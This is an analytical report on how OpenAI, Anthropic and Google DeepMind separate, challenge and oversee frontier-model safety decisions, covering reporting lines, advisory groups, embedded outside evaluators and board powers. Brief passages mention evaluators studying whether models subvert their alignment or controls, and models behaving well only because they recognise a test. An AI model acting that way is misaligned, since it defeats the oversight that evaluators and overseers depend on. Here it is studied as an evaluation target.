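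The reporting line matters more than the team's name. The subject leaders report to Jain, who reports to Glaese. Glaese reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* in the newsletter aidatumpoint. The newsletter is a weak source, but Chen announced the change, which fits its account. If it is right, the people who test for catastrophic risk answer through three layers of management to the executive in charge of research.

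Under the Preparedness Framework, the SAG oversees the framework's design and implementation "in partnership with the safety organization leader". That leader could now be either Jain or Glaese, and both work within the merged research and safety organisation.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* from May lists the head of preparedness among the people who may propose changes, but it has been unclear since August whether anyone has that job.

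### Where each role fits

| Role | Who holds it or fills it | Closest line | Separation from development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | Amodei, Altman and Google DeepMind's chief executive | First, as owners of the risk | None, and the model expects none |
| Anthropic's RSO | Jared Kaplan, chief science officer | Second by duties, first by main job | Weak |
| OpenAI's SAG | The chief executive or a designee picks the members | Second | Depends on the members, whom OpenAI does not list |
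| OpenAI's safety teams | Saachi Jain, under Mia Glaese | First and second | Possibly separate people, but a shared vice president |
| OpenAI's legal and compliance staff | General counsel and chief compliance officer | Second | Strong |
| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg, chief AGI scientist | Second | Weak at the top |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Lila Ibrahim and Helen King | Second | Fairly strong |
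| Launch Review forum | Not public | Unclear | Unknown |

None of these roles belongs in the third line. Anthropic comes closest to having one, through the outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. That review covers much of what an internal auditor would check, but it happens only about once a year, whereas an internal auditor could look into a problem as it arose.

OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it conducts "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" to make sure its risk management functions follow the document. The staff who do this are part of management, so they are second-line. The framework does not mention internal audit, which would be the third line. Google has described its allocation of responsibilities too generally for an outsider to tell whether it has a third line.

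OpenAI is stricter about separating roles in computer security than in decisions about model risk. Under its Preparedness Framework, outside auditors regularly check the controls that protect its most capable models, and changes to critical infrastructure should have approval from more than one person. OpenAI also limits access to its systems according to the "separation of duties". The chief executive, however, can accept a model's residual risk alone.

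OpenAI has since brought in outsiders, announcing in November 2026 that staff from four AI safety and research organisations would become "embedded assessors" to examine how it evaluates and manages risk. Unlike an internal team, the assessors do not work for OpenAI, but their independence is less useful if they cannot find out what is happening there. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages.

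Apollo Research, one of the four, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts this with the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

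### Do the roles fall short of NIST?

The case against the companies has two premises and a conclusion:

1. NIST recommends that those who build models be separate from those who verify and validate them.
2. People who lead development hold several of the companies' oversight roles, or choose who holds them.
3. Therefore the companies do not do what NIST recommends.

The statement about NIST is accurate, though the recommendation is weaker than a numbered outcome.

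A company could reply that the note is about verifying models, while the people in these roles approve them. When Kaplan approves a Risk Report, he relies on tests that other people ran. On a strict reading of the note, this reply defeats the argument, because a developer could keep its testers separate from its engineers and still let its chief scientist make the final decision.

The conclusion holds only if the reasons for separating testers from developers also apply to approvers. NIST's main reasons are groupthink and the sunk cost fallacy, the habit of continuing with something because of the time and money already spent on it. Both seem at least as dangerous in an approver, because a tester who has grown attached to a model may write a generous report, but an approver can release the model.

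This does not mean that approvers should have no part in development. Someone has to weigh a model's benefits against its dangers, and a person with no responsibility for the benefits might refuse everything. In the three lines model, the managers who run an activity decide whether to take its risks, so it is unremarkable that Altman and Amodei make these decisions.

The objection is stronger against the RSO, because the job combines approval with monitoring. The RSO also interprets the policy, oversees its implementation, and receives reports that the company has broken it. An employee's report that the research department had skipped a required test would go to the person who leads the company's science.

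The claim that leaders of development hold the oversight roles is only partly true. It fits Kaplan and Legg but not King, and it fits Ibrahim only if a chief operating officer counts as a leader of development. At OpenAI, the claim depends on the chief executive's power to appoint SAG members. A chief executive can appoint an independent person, just as governments appoint judges who rule against them. But judges usually have long terms or protection from dismissal, whereas SAG members need the chief executive or his designee to reappoint them every year.

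The companies have a better defence under MEASURE 1.3, because internal assessors are enough if they did not build the system. All three could plausibly show that they use such assessors, and Kaplan's position would not matter. The argument therefore fails as a claim that the companies have missed a numbered outcome, but it can still succeed as a claim that they have ignored advice suited to developers of very dangerous systems, such as the Playbook's suggestion of separate management for development and testing.

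Defenders of the present arrangements also say, with some justification, that only people close to the work understand it. Few people can judge whether a model failed a hacking test because it lacked the ability or because the testers gave it poor tools, and many of those who can are employed by the same few companies. Von Arx made a related point about outside assessors, saying that employees "help you find your blind spots".

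The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance for banks accepted that the people who built a model might be best placed to do some of the validation, as long as an independent party critically reviewed their work. An AI company could likewise have its researchers run the most technical tests, and have someone who reports to a different manager check their choices and repeat a few of the tests. The need for expertise is a reason to involve developers in oversight, but it does not require them to lead it.

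OpenAI departs from the NIST Playbook's advice on separate management, because safety testing and research now share a vice president. Anthropic's problem is with approval and monitoring, because its safety officer is also its chief scientist. Its testing may be better separated from development, as Fortune reported in September 2025 that the Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in the company's models, belonged to the policy division. Google DeepMind has not published enough about who manages its tests to support a finding either way.

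### Three hard cases

The arrangements at these companies are harder to judge than, for example, a head of sales approving safety reports, because each has a real advantage.

Jared Kaplan is both Anthropic's chief scientist and its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). He can understand the evidence without having it explained to him, and as a co-founder he is difficult to ignore. A compliance officer hired from a bank might have a fully separate reporting line but no influence over researchers. But when Kaplan refuses a model, he delays his own department's work. The conflict is sharpest over the threshold for automated research, where the RSO has to interpret a rule about how fast AI is accelerating the company's progress. A strict reading could bring more outside scrutiny of research he leads.

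Anthropic could keep the advantage by splitting the RSO's job. Kaplan would still approve models alongside Amodei, and another executive would interpret the policy and receive reports of violations. This would be close to the EU code's division of duties. Anthropic has signed the code, so it may already have given the monitoring to someone else under its separate compliance framework. If so, it should explain how that person's work relates to the RSO's.

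Nothing in OpenAI's framework prevents a researcher who helped train the company's last model from chairing the Safety Advisory Group for a year and then returning to her old team. She would know where the tests were weak, and her short term would give her less time to become comfortable with the executives she advises. But she would spend the year judging models made by her past and future colleagues, and the chair makes any final decisions the group needs.

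If OpenAI barred researchers from serving as chair, it would lose too much knowledge. It could instead exclude the chair from cases involving models they had worked on, lengthen the term, and have the board's safety committee approve the appointment. A longer term would weaken the benefit of rotation, but a chair who could not be reappointed would have less reason to please the person who chose them.

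**A safety team embedded in training.** Chen defended the July merger in his memo, writing that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which made safety harder to coordinate. He said publicly that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

A team that first sees a model two weeks before launch can add a filter, but it can't change what the model learned months earlier. Safety researchers who work alongside the training staff can remove dangerous material from the data or change what the model is rewarded for.

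These researchers are building part of the product, however, so they belong in the first line. If they also decide whether their safeguards are good enough, nobody in the second line has checked them. OpenAI's framework guards against this by having staff write the reports and the SAG judge them. Whether that protection still works depends on who is on the SAG. OpenAI describes the members as safety leaders, and since July the safety teams have reported to Glaese. If most members work for her, the group is reviewing its own department, but the merger has done much less harm if most come from security, legal and policy. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how many members report outside research, without naming them.

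### How outside assessors score the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies in its safety index. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied mostly on public material, plus a survey that five of the companies completed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

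| Category | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Overall, July 2026 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |
| Overall, previous edition | C+ | C+ | C |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind the three highest grades for governance and accountability. Meta is next with a D+, and four of the other five companies fail. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C between the two editions. The reviewers graded OpenAI before the reported changes to its preparedness team.

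The governance grade is based on only four indicators. In the 2025 editions, that category mainly covered companies' legal structures and whistleblowing policies, so it is a poor measure of whether testers and developers have different managers. The December 2025 edition found that the leading companies lacked "independent oversight", as The Independent reported, but that was a judgement on the industry as a whole.

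SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, looks more closely at the frameworks. Its method draws on risk management in safety-critical industries and has four parts, which are risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling, Murray and colleagues set out a version of this method with 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They scored twelve companies between 8% and 35%, and calculated that a company could reach 52% by adopting all the best practices already in the others' frameworks.

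These scores are now out of date, because Anthropic has since rewritten its policy and Google DeepMind has added its governance section. They also measure what a company has written down, so a developer with a well-separated but unpublished structure would score badly. A company could also score well despite weak separation. Anthropic has the best governance grade in the 2026 index, yet it made its chief scientist its safety officer.

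## Whether anyone can effectively challenge a decision

A separate reporting line makes a reviewer more likely to speak freely, but a chief executive can still hear her objection and release the model anyway. She also needs some way to make him take it seriously.

### Incentives, competence and influence

The term "effective challenge" comes from guidance on model risk that two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued in April 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the Fed's number for it. It mostly concerns statistical models, such as formulas that estimate how many borrowers will default. The supervisors defined effective challenge as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get someone to make appropriate changes. It depends on three conditions:

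- Incentives: people criticise more freely when they are separate from the developers and when the company's pay and culture reward them for it.
- Competence: they need enough technical knowledge to analyse the model and find its faults.
- Influence: they can get the company to act, because they have explicit authority, high standing or the support of senior managers.

Supervisors can revise or withdraw guidance like SR 11-7, which never applied to AI developers as such. Its 2011 definition of effective challenge matters here because NIST refers to it in the Playbook.

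Under this definition, separating reviewers from developers helps with incentives but does not guarantee competence or influence. For example, a contractor who reviews a model's biology tests may be independent of the developers and know more virology than any of them, but she has no influence if her report goes to a middle manager who files it without acting on it. An engineer who helped to train the model might persuade the chief executive to delay it because he has trusted her for years, but she may not want to object to her own work.

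### Advisers and commenters inside the companies

| Channel | Incentives | Competence | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Mixed, because Leadership reappoints members each year | High | Recommends, and Leadership can refuse |
| Anthropic's staff comments on Risk Reports | Mixed, because the commenters are employees | High | The CEO, the RSO, the board and the LTBT all receive the comments, but nobody has to answer them |
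| Anthropic's readers of unredacted reports | Mixed, for the same reason | Varies | Can object, but only after approval |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Depends on the members | Probably high | Not public |

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has more influence than its name suggests. It approves OpenAI's threat models, which describe how a dangerous ability could lead to severe harm, and OpenAI bases its thresholds on them. If the SAG rates an AI model High and finds the safeguards insufficient, a chief executive who disagrees has to explain why they are good enough, which is harder than explaining why he wants to launch.

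Advisers without a veto can often get their way by delaying a decision, for example by asking for more tests and meetings until a launch date has passed. OpenAI's rule against a "filibuster" prevents this. The rule is defensible, since advisers should not gain a veto by never finishing their work. But it leaves the SAG with little except persuasion, because Leadership does not have to wait for a recommendation or tell the group why it rejected one.

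The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could make the SAG harder to ignore. It has "visibility into processes" and can require reports from Leadership, and the board can reverse a decision. But the framework does not give the SAG its own route to the committee. If Leadership rejected the group's advice and launched the model the next day, the directors might not find out in time unless Leadership told them. OpenAI could fix this in its rewrite by having the SAG's chair notify the committee whenever Leadership overrules the group or goes ahead without it.

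Anthropic handles this better in one respect. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) must pass staff comments on a Risk Report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), so withholding an awkward comment from the directors would break company policy. Staff therefore have a reason to comment even if they suspect the executives will dismiss their concerns.

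But nobody has to reply to the comments, and the board normally sees them only after the executives have decided.

Anthropic must also give the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. They receive the final version, so they cannot change the decision it records, but they can compare the report with what they know. If it states that a monitoring system ran continuously, for example, an engineer who remembers a two-week failure in May can point this out. Employees can also object if the public version hides something important, and Anthropic's policy anticipates such objections.

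Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received the unredacted report. Anthropic said it restricted access because the company had grown and some of the information was too sensitive to share that widely. The limit is reasonable, but the value of the check now depends partly on who the 200 are. If most of them work on safety and security, they may miss errors that someone on the training team would notice.

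Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, which the company's chief AGI scientist led in 2025, presumably has the competence and standing to challenge a decision. But Google's framework does not specify whether an executive must respond to the council's recommendations, or whether the council can take a disagreement to Alphabet's board. The council may have a great deal of influence, but that influence would depend on its members and could be lost when they leave.

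### Reports from staff

Anthropic staff who sit on none of these bodies can still report possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), anonymously or under their own names. They can choose who receives the report, and the options must include the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a member of the board. An employee who thinks the research department skipped a required test can therefore bypass the RSO, who also leads the company's science.

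Anthropic must investigate reports promptly, record its findings, and correct any problem it substantiates. The board's quarterly updates include reports the company has not substantiated, which makes it harder for managers to hide a complaint from the board by rejecting it. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must notify the board promptly, but it can choose whether to tell the public. The company also promises to protect people who make reports from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could stop current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns.

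In February 2026, Anthropic added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. This should help those who are unsure whether they have grounds for a report.

All of this applies to breaches of the policy. The rewritten RSP leaves more decisions to Anthropic executives' judgement, so an employee could think a release reckless and still have no violation to report. She could send her views to the RSO or comment on the next Risk Report, but Anthropic would not have to investigate her concern or mention it to the board.

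OpenAI's wording is broader. Any employee can use its Raising Concerns Policy to report potential violations of the Preparedness Framework or raise concerns about how OpenAI implements it. A complaint that the SAG had too little time to read a report would seem to qualify, even if nobody had broken a rule. OpenAI commits to tracking and investigating reports of violations, but the framework does not specify who receives them or require regular updates to the board.

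Google's framework mentions procedures for escalating problems without describing a channel for staff.

California's SB 53 sets a minimum for all three companies. A large developer must give employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents a way to report anonymously. It must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The law also forbids retaliation against these employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager when they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

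These protections cover a fairly narrow group. A biologist on the testing team would qualify, but a salesperson who learned that a customer had an unfiltered version of the model probably would not. She would have to rely on general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report illegal conduct.

Employees also judge a channel by what happens to people who speak up. OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers who worked closely on an outside report about the Hugging Face breach, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the dismissals, justified or not, may discourage others from talking to outside assessors. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping secrets, but staff who cannot tell what they are allowed to share will tend to say less.

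### Outside reviews that the frameworks provide for

For an external review of a Risk Report, Anthropic has to choose reviewers who meet its independence tests and whom the LTBT approves.

The independence tests are fairly strict:

- Reviewers need significant experience of evaluating dangerous abilities, and should know how such tests can mislead. A model might, for instance, behave well only because it has recognised a test.
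- They need reasons to be candid. They should not be a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on working with Anthropic and similar companies.
- The organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. Nor can the individual reviewers or anyone above them in their reporting chain, and none of these people can be a relative, partner or housemate of someone at Anthropic.

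These tests cover incentives and competence well, but the word "entirely" is weak. The consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic has chosen as an evaluator, earns most of its money elsewhere. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture could probably meet the wording of the candour test and still have a strong reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. The LTBT could refuse to approve it for a formal review of a Risk Report.

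Influence is the weaker condition because reviewers may comment too late to change a decision. Anthropic must send them the report within a week of submitting it to the board and the LTBT, and asks them to comment within 30 days. If the board received a report on 1 March, reviewers might receive it on 8 March and publish on 7 April, but Anthropic could release a model covered by the report's plans on 15 March. Anthropic says it will try to have full reviews finished before the board and the LTBT consider a report, and may require this later.

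The reviewers' public comments could still affect the next decision. Reviewers must address whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree with its main claims, and how Anthropic could reduce the risk further. They also assess the redactions, including whether Anthropic removed anything relevant to their disagreements. They can publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. But Anthropic does not commit to answering their recommendations.

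Anthropic's roughly annual outside review is limited to the company's procedures, so it could reveal that only 150 employees received an unredacted report, but not that the report was wrong.

OpenAI decides at almost every step whether to seek outside review. The SAG "may opt" to obtain independent expert opinions on the evidence it receives, which it then considers. If OpenAI decides that a deployment needs deeper testing, it will work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible". It makes a similar commitment on testing safeguards. A confident SAG could therefore approve a dangerous model without consulting anyone outside the company.

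Google DeepMind involves outside experts as needed, so it has the same freedom. At both companies, outsiders are least likely to be involved when insiders are wrongly sure of themselves, which is when a challenge would be most useful.

### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Most outside testers see a model late and know only what the developer tells them. An embedded evaluator could observe the model's development, follow the decisions about it, and ask staff about their concerns.

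Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement on 15 October, with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space, and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

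Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for evaluators. Only METR is in the highest tier, and the others have less freedom. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

A month later, OpenAI announced four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study how AI models behave or work internally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which several AI companies agreed to independent assessment. thezvi notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier and stronger promise.

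| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of the internal risk assessment teams | Agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, and selected tests and documents |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR as colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has authorised | Researchers who can provide context |
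| Limits on publication | Narrow redactions | Redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions, and nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |

In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says its team will study whether models try to subvert their own alignment, their successors' alignment or the controls on them during training, testing and internal use. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. That matters because OpenAI can limit the evidence Apollo publishes to support its conclusions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

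Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a point, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. For example, if an employee mentioned that managers ignored an alert and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could write that OpenAI had declined to confirm some information relevant to its findings, but readers would have to guess what it was.

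Transluce's terms are the most interesting because they include access to the board. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can refuse requests for more access, although Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the SSC and can take disagreements about access or redactions directly to that committee. This gives a nonprofit on a six-week visit a clearer written route to the directors than OpenAI's own SAG has.

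The other two assessments are narrower. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. METR had proposed a broad survey, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is smaller. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, and those researchers are the main audience for its work. This could make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to challenging OpenAI's decisions. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If the report is true, Goodfire might one day want another offer, which gives it a reason to be agreeable.

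thezvi objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, said that he had seen auditors negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman's promise should have made unnecessary.

The criticism is fair in that the programme falls short of what was promised, but less fair as a judgement of a programme that has barely started. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a second assessment in early 2027, which should cover how test results inform decisions to release models. That would bring an outsider much closer to the decisions that the SAG advises on.

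OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on disclosing conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and settling disputes. Rules on these subjects make sense because an assessor who hopes to join the company may write a more lenient report.

Both companies still choose their evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares this access to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison is too generous, because bank inspectors work for a regulator with legal powers, and the bank cannot choose them or decline to renew their access.

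Legislation can remove some of this discretion. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, so a developer it covers cannot decide that the time is not right for one. An auditor can expose a bad process but cannot stop a release, so it needs a board or a regulator to act on the findings.

### What outside reviews have changed

Anthropic has the longer recent record of reviews. Over the past year it has worked with METR on several reviews of its Risk Reports. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, published a pilot review of the Risk Report before August's and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, so it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. CNA reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards.

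These reviews are harder to connect to a particular change in a decision about a model, though evaluators have clearly influenced the terms of their own work. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. METR publicly proposed private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced terms that included much of what METR had proposed.

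OpenAI left a more useful record in August 2025, when it released open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It asked outside experts, including METR, to review how it had estimated the worst that someone could do with the models. It then published a list of the recommendations it had adopted and those it had not, so readers could see that the experts had changed the tests and could judge OpenAI's reasons for refusing the rest.

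Anthropic could do the same for its Risk Reports by publishing a short reply to every recommendation. The company could still reject a recommendation, but rejecting the same advice repeatedly would become increasingly awkward to defend.

### Whether advice without a veto is enough

The SAG, Anthropic's commenters and the embedded evaluators can criticise a decision but not block it, so someone could reasonably conclude that none of them provides effective challenge.

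SR 11-7 gives some support to this view. It warns that challenge may fail without enough influence to get people to act on it, and it calls for staff with control responsibilities to have the authority to restrict the use of a model. A bank's model risk department can tell traders to stop using a faulty formula, whereas the SAG can only recommend that Altman take a similar step. A chief executive would also be most tempted to reject good advice when a rival is about to release its own model, because the pressure on an AI company is greatest then.

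However, the guidance does not require a veto for effective challenge. It lists explicit authority as one source of influence, alongside standing and support from senior managers. Doctors, for example, routinely follow a specialist's advice that they could ignore, partly because they would struggle to justify ignoring it if the patient died.

A veto also has drawbacks. A group that can block any launch shares responsibility for each one it allows, and its members may become reluctant to admit later that they were wrong. Chief executives would also have more reason to appoint agreeable members. An adviser without a veto can be blunter, and may ask for a delay on weaker evidence than a veto would require.

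I find the case for advice more convincing, but only if the chief executive cannot easily overrule the advisers. He should have to record his reasons, and someone with the power to reverse him should see the advice before the launch. OpenAI's framework falls short of this standard because it does not require Leadership to answer the SAG or send the SAG's objections to the board. Altman may treat the SAG's recommendations as close to binding, but a successor would not have to.

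Anthropic's comments meet more of the standard because they go to the board and the LTBT automatically, but they usually arrive after the decision. METR's position at Anthropic is strong because it can tell the public that Anthropic ignored a danger, and customers, regulators and future shareholders would notice. But this works only if METR finishes its assessment in time, and Anthropic could launch first.

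Both companies could fix the timing with the same rule. If the chief executive wanted to release a model against the SAG's written advice, or over a serious unresolved objection from staff or an embedded evaluator, the directors would receive the advice or objection and his reply at least three working days before launch. He would keep the final decision unless they intervened. The rule would need an exception for emergencies, such as an urgent fix for a model already in use, where waiting could do more harm than the release.

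## What boards and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can stop

A chief executive can usually replace a safety officer or an adviser, but only the directors can replace him. If Sam Altman released a model against the advice of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), its members could argue with him or resign. The directors could order him to withdraw the model and dismiss him if he refused. Unlike advisers, directors also owe legal duties to the organisation.

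Most board directors have other jobs, meet a few times a year, and learn about a model mainly from the executives they oversee. The power to stop any launch does little good if directors first hear of a problem in the news. So it matters what each body learns and when, who sits on it, what it can block, and whether it has ever blocked anything.

### The right to reverse a decision at OpenAI

OpenAI gave its board written power over model decisions in December 2023, a month after the directors dismissed Altman and took him back within days. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) called the chief executive, or his designee, the "default decision-maker", but the board could reverse a decision or order a different course of action.

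The OpenAI framework now in force, from April 2025, keeps that sentence almost word for word. But the company has dropped most of the rules that would have told directors there was something to reverse. Under the 2023 version:

- the SAG's chair shared each case with the board when sending it to Leadership;
- the board received the relevant documents without having to ask;
- a monthly report from the preparedness team went to the board as well as to Leadership and the SAG;
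- the board could ask for independent audits of the test results;
- Leadership consulted the board when appointing the SAG's members.

The current decision-making rules include none of these, so directors might have to know about a disagreement between Altman and the SAG before they could ask about it. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could solve this itself by making a standing request for every SAG recommendation, and it may already have done so.

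### How the Safety and Security Committee changed

When OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, its members included Altman and three other directors, Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman (OpenAI, 2024). The other five members were senior employees, including the chief scientist and the head of preparedness, so six of the nine worked for the company whose safety they were reviewing. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes.

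As a result of that review, OpenAI announced in September, in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board. Its chair would be Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, along with Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general who had joined in June. Altman, Taylor and the employees were no longer listed as members.

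This was an improvement because Kolter can read a technical report without relying on an executive to interpret it, and the chief executive no longer helps to judge his own decisions. OpenAI also said the committee would receive briefings on the evaluations for major releases, regular technical reports on current and future models, and reports on monitoring after release. Its members would meet safety and security staff, which would give them a source of information other than senior management. They had already reviewed the safety assessment of o1, the model OpenAI was releasing that month.

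OpenAI and the officials who deal with it have described the power over releases in several ways:

| Date | Where | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | First Preparedness Framework | The board may reverse a decision |
| May 2024 | Announcement of the committee | The committee makes recommendations to the board |
| September 2024 | Update on safety practices | The committee, along with the full board, can delay a release until safety concerns are addressed |
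| February 2025 | Update on voluntary commitments | The committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved |
| April 2025 | Current Preparedness Framework | The committee can review a decision, and the board may reverse it |
| October 2025 | Delaware attorney general's statement | The committee can stop the release of a new product |
| November 2026 | Article on managing frontier risk | The committee oversees safety determinations |

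In its February 2025 update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described a committee that could delay a model by itself. Two months later, the framework left reversing decisions to the full board, so Kolter's committee would have needed the support of directors outside it.

In 2024 OpenAI also planned a single safety and security framework, with success criteria for launches, that the committee would approve. It is unclear whether the 2025 Preparedness Framework is that document. Under the 2025 framework, Leadership decides on amendments.

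### What the attorneys general obtained

The Delaware statement came out of OpenAI's restructuring. A nonprofit had controlled the business since its creation. In October 2025 the company turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that commits to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the change in court, but agreed not to object on certain conditions.

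Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, obtained several commitments from OpenAI about its safety committee. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the committee would stay with the nonprofit's board and could "oversee and review" OpenAI's technology development and stop a release. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board. OpenAI must also give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes in its governance.

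The requirement for separate directors addresses a serious overlap between the nonprofit's board and the company's. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, the two boards had the same members when the restructuring finished, except for Kolter, who sat only on the nonprofit's. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, pointed out that this undermined the nonprofit's power to hire and fire the company's directors, because its board members would be firing themselves.

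OpenAI needed only one more director who did not sit on both boards to meet Delaware's minimum of two, due in late October 2026. Two such directors could not outvote the others, who would all sit on both boards, but someone other than Kolter would be able to object without also having a role in the business.

The other main condition limits what directors may consider. In a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed that on safety and security issues the company's directors must consider only the mission, not the financial interests of stockholders. The rule also applies to decisions by SSC members.

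Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and called this rule the most important. The campaign, which Hedley helped to organise, still thought the restructuring was contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but a substantial improvement on the original proposal. Not For Private Gain (2026) again called the rule the most important concession in September.

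A company director normally has to consider profit, so one who voted to keep a lucrative model off the market would have to worry about the shareholders. This rule removes that worry. It also covers expensive safeguards, such as the monitoring OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face breach, which Constantin reports adds about 20% in computing overhead. A director could not vote against that monitoring on the grounds that it hurts the share price.

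But OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director could sincerely argue that this requires OpenAI to stay ahead of less careful rivals, and that it needs the revenue from a launch to do so. The rule excludes shareholders' returns as a reason but still allows this argument, which often supports the same decision.

The foundation also has a financial interest in OpenAI. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) put the foundation's stake at about 26% of the company, worth $130 billion at the time. If stopping a model cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the foundation would lose $13 billion it could have spent on charity. CalMatters asked OpenAI what safeguards, if any, protect the foundation's independence and received no reply.

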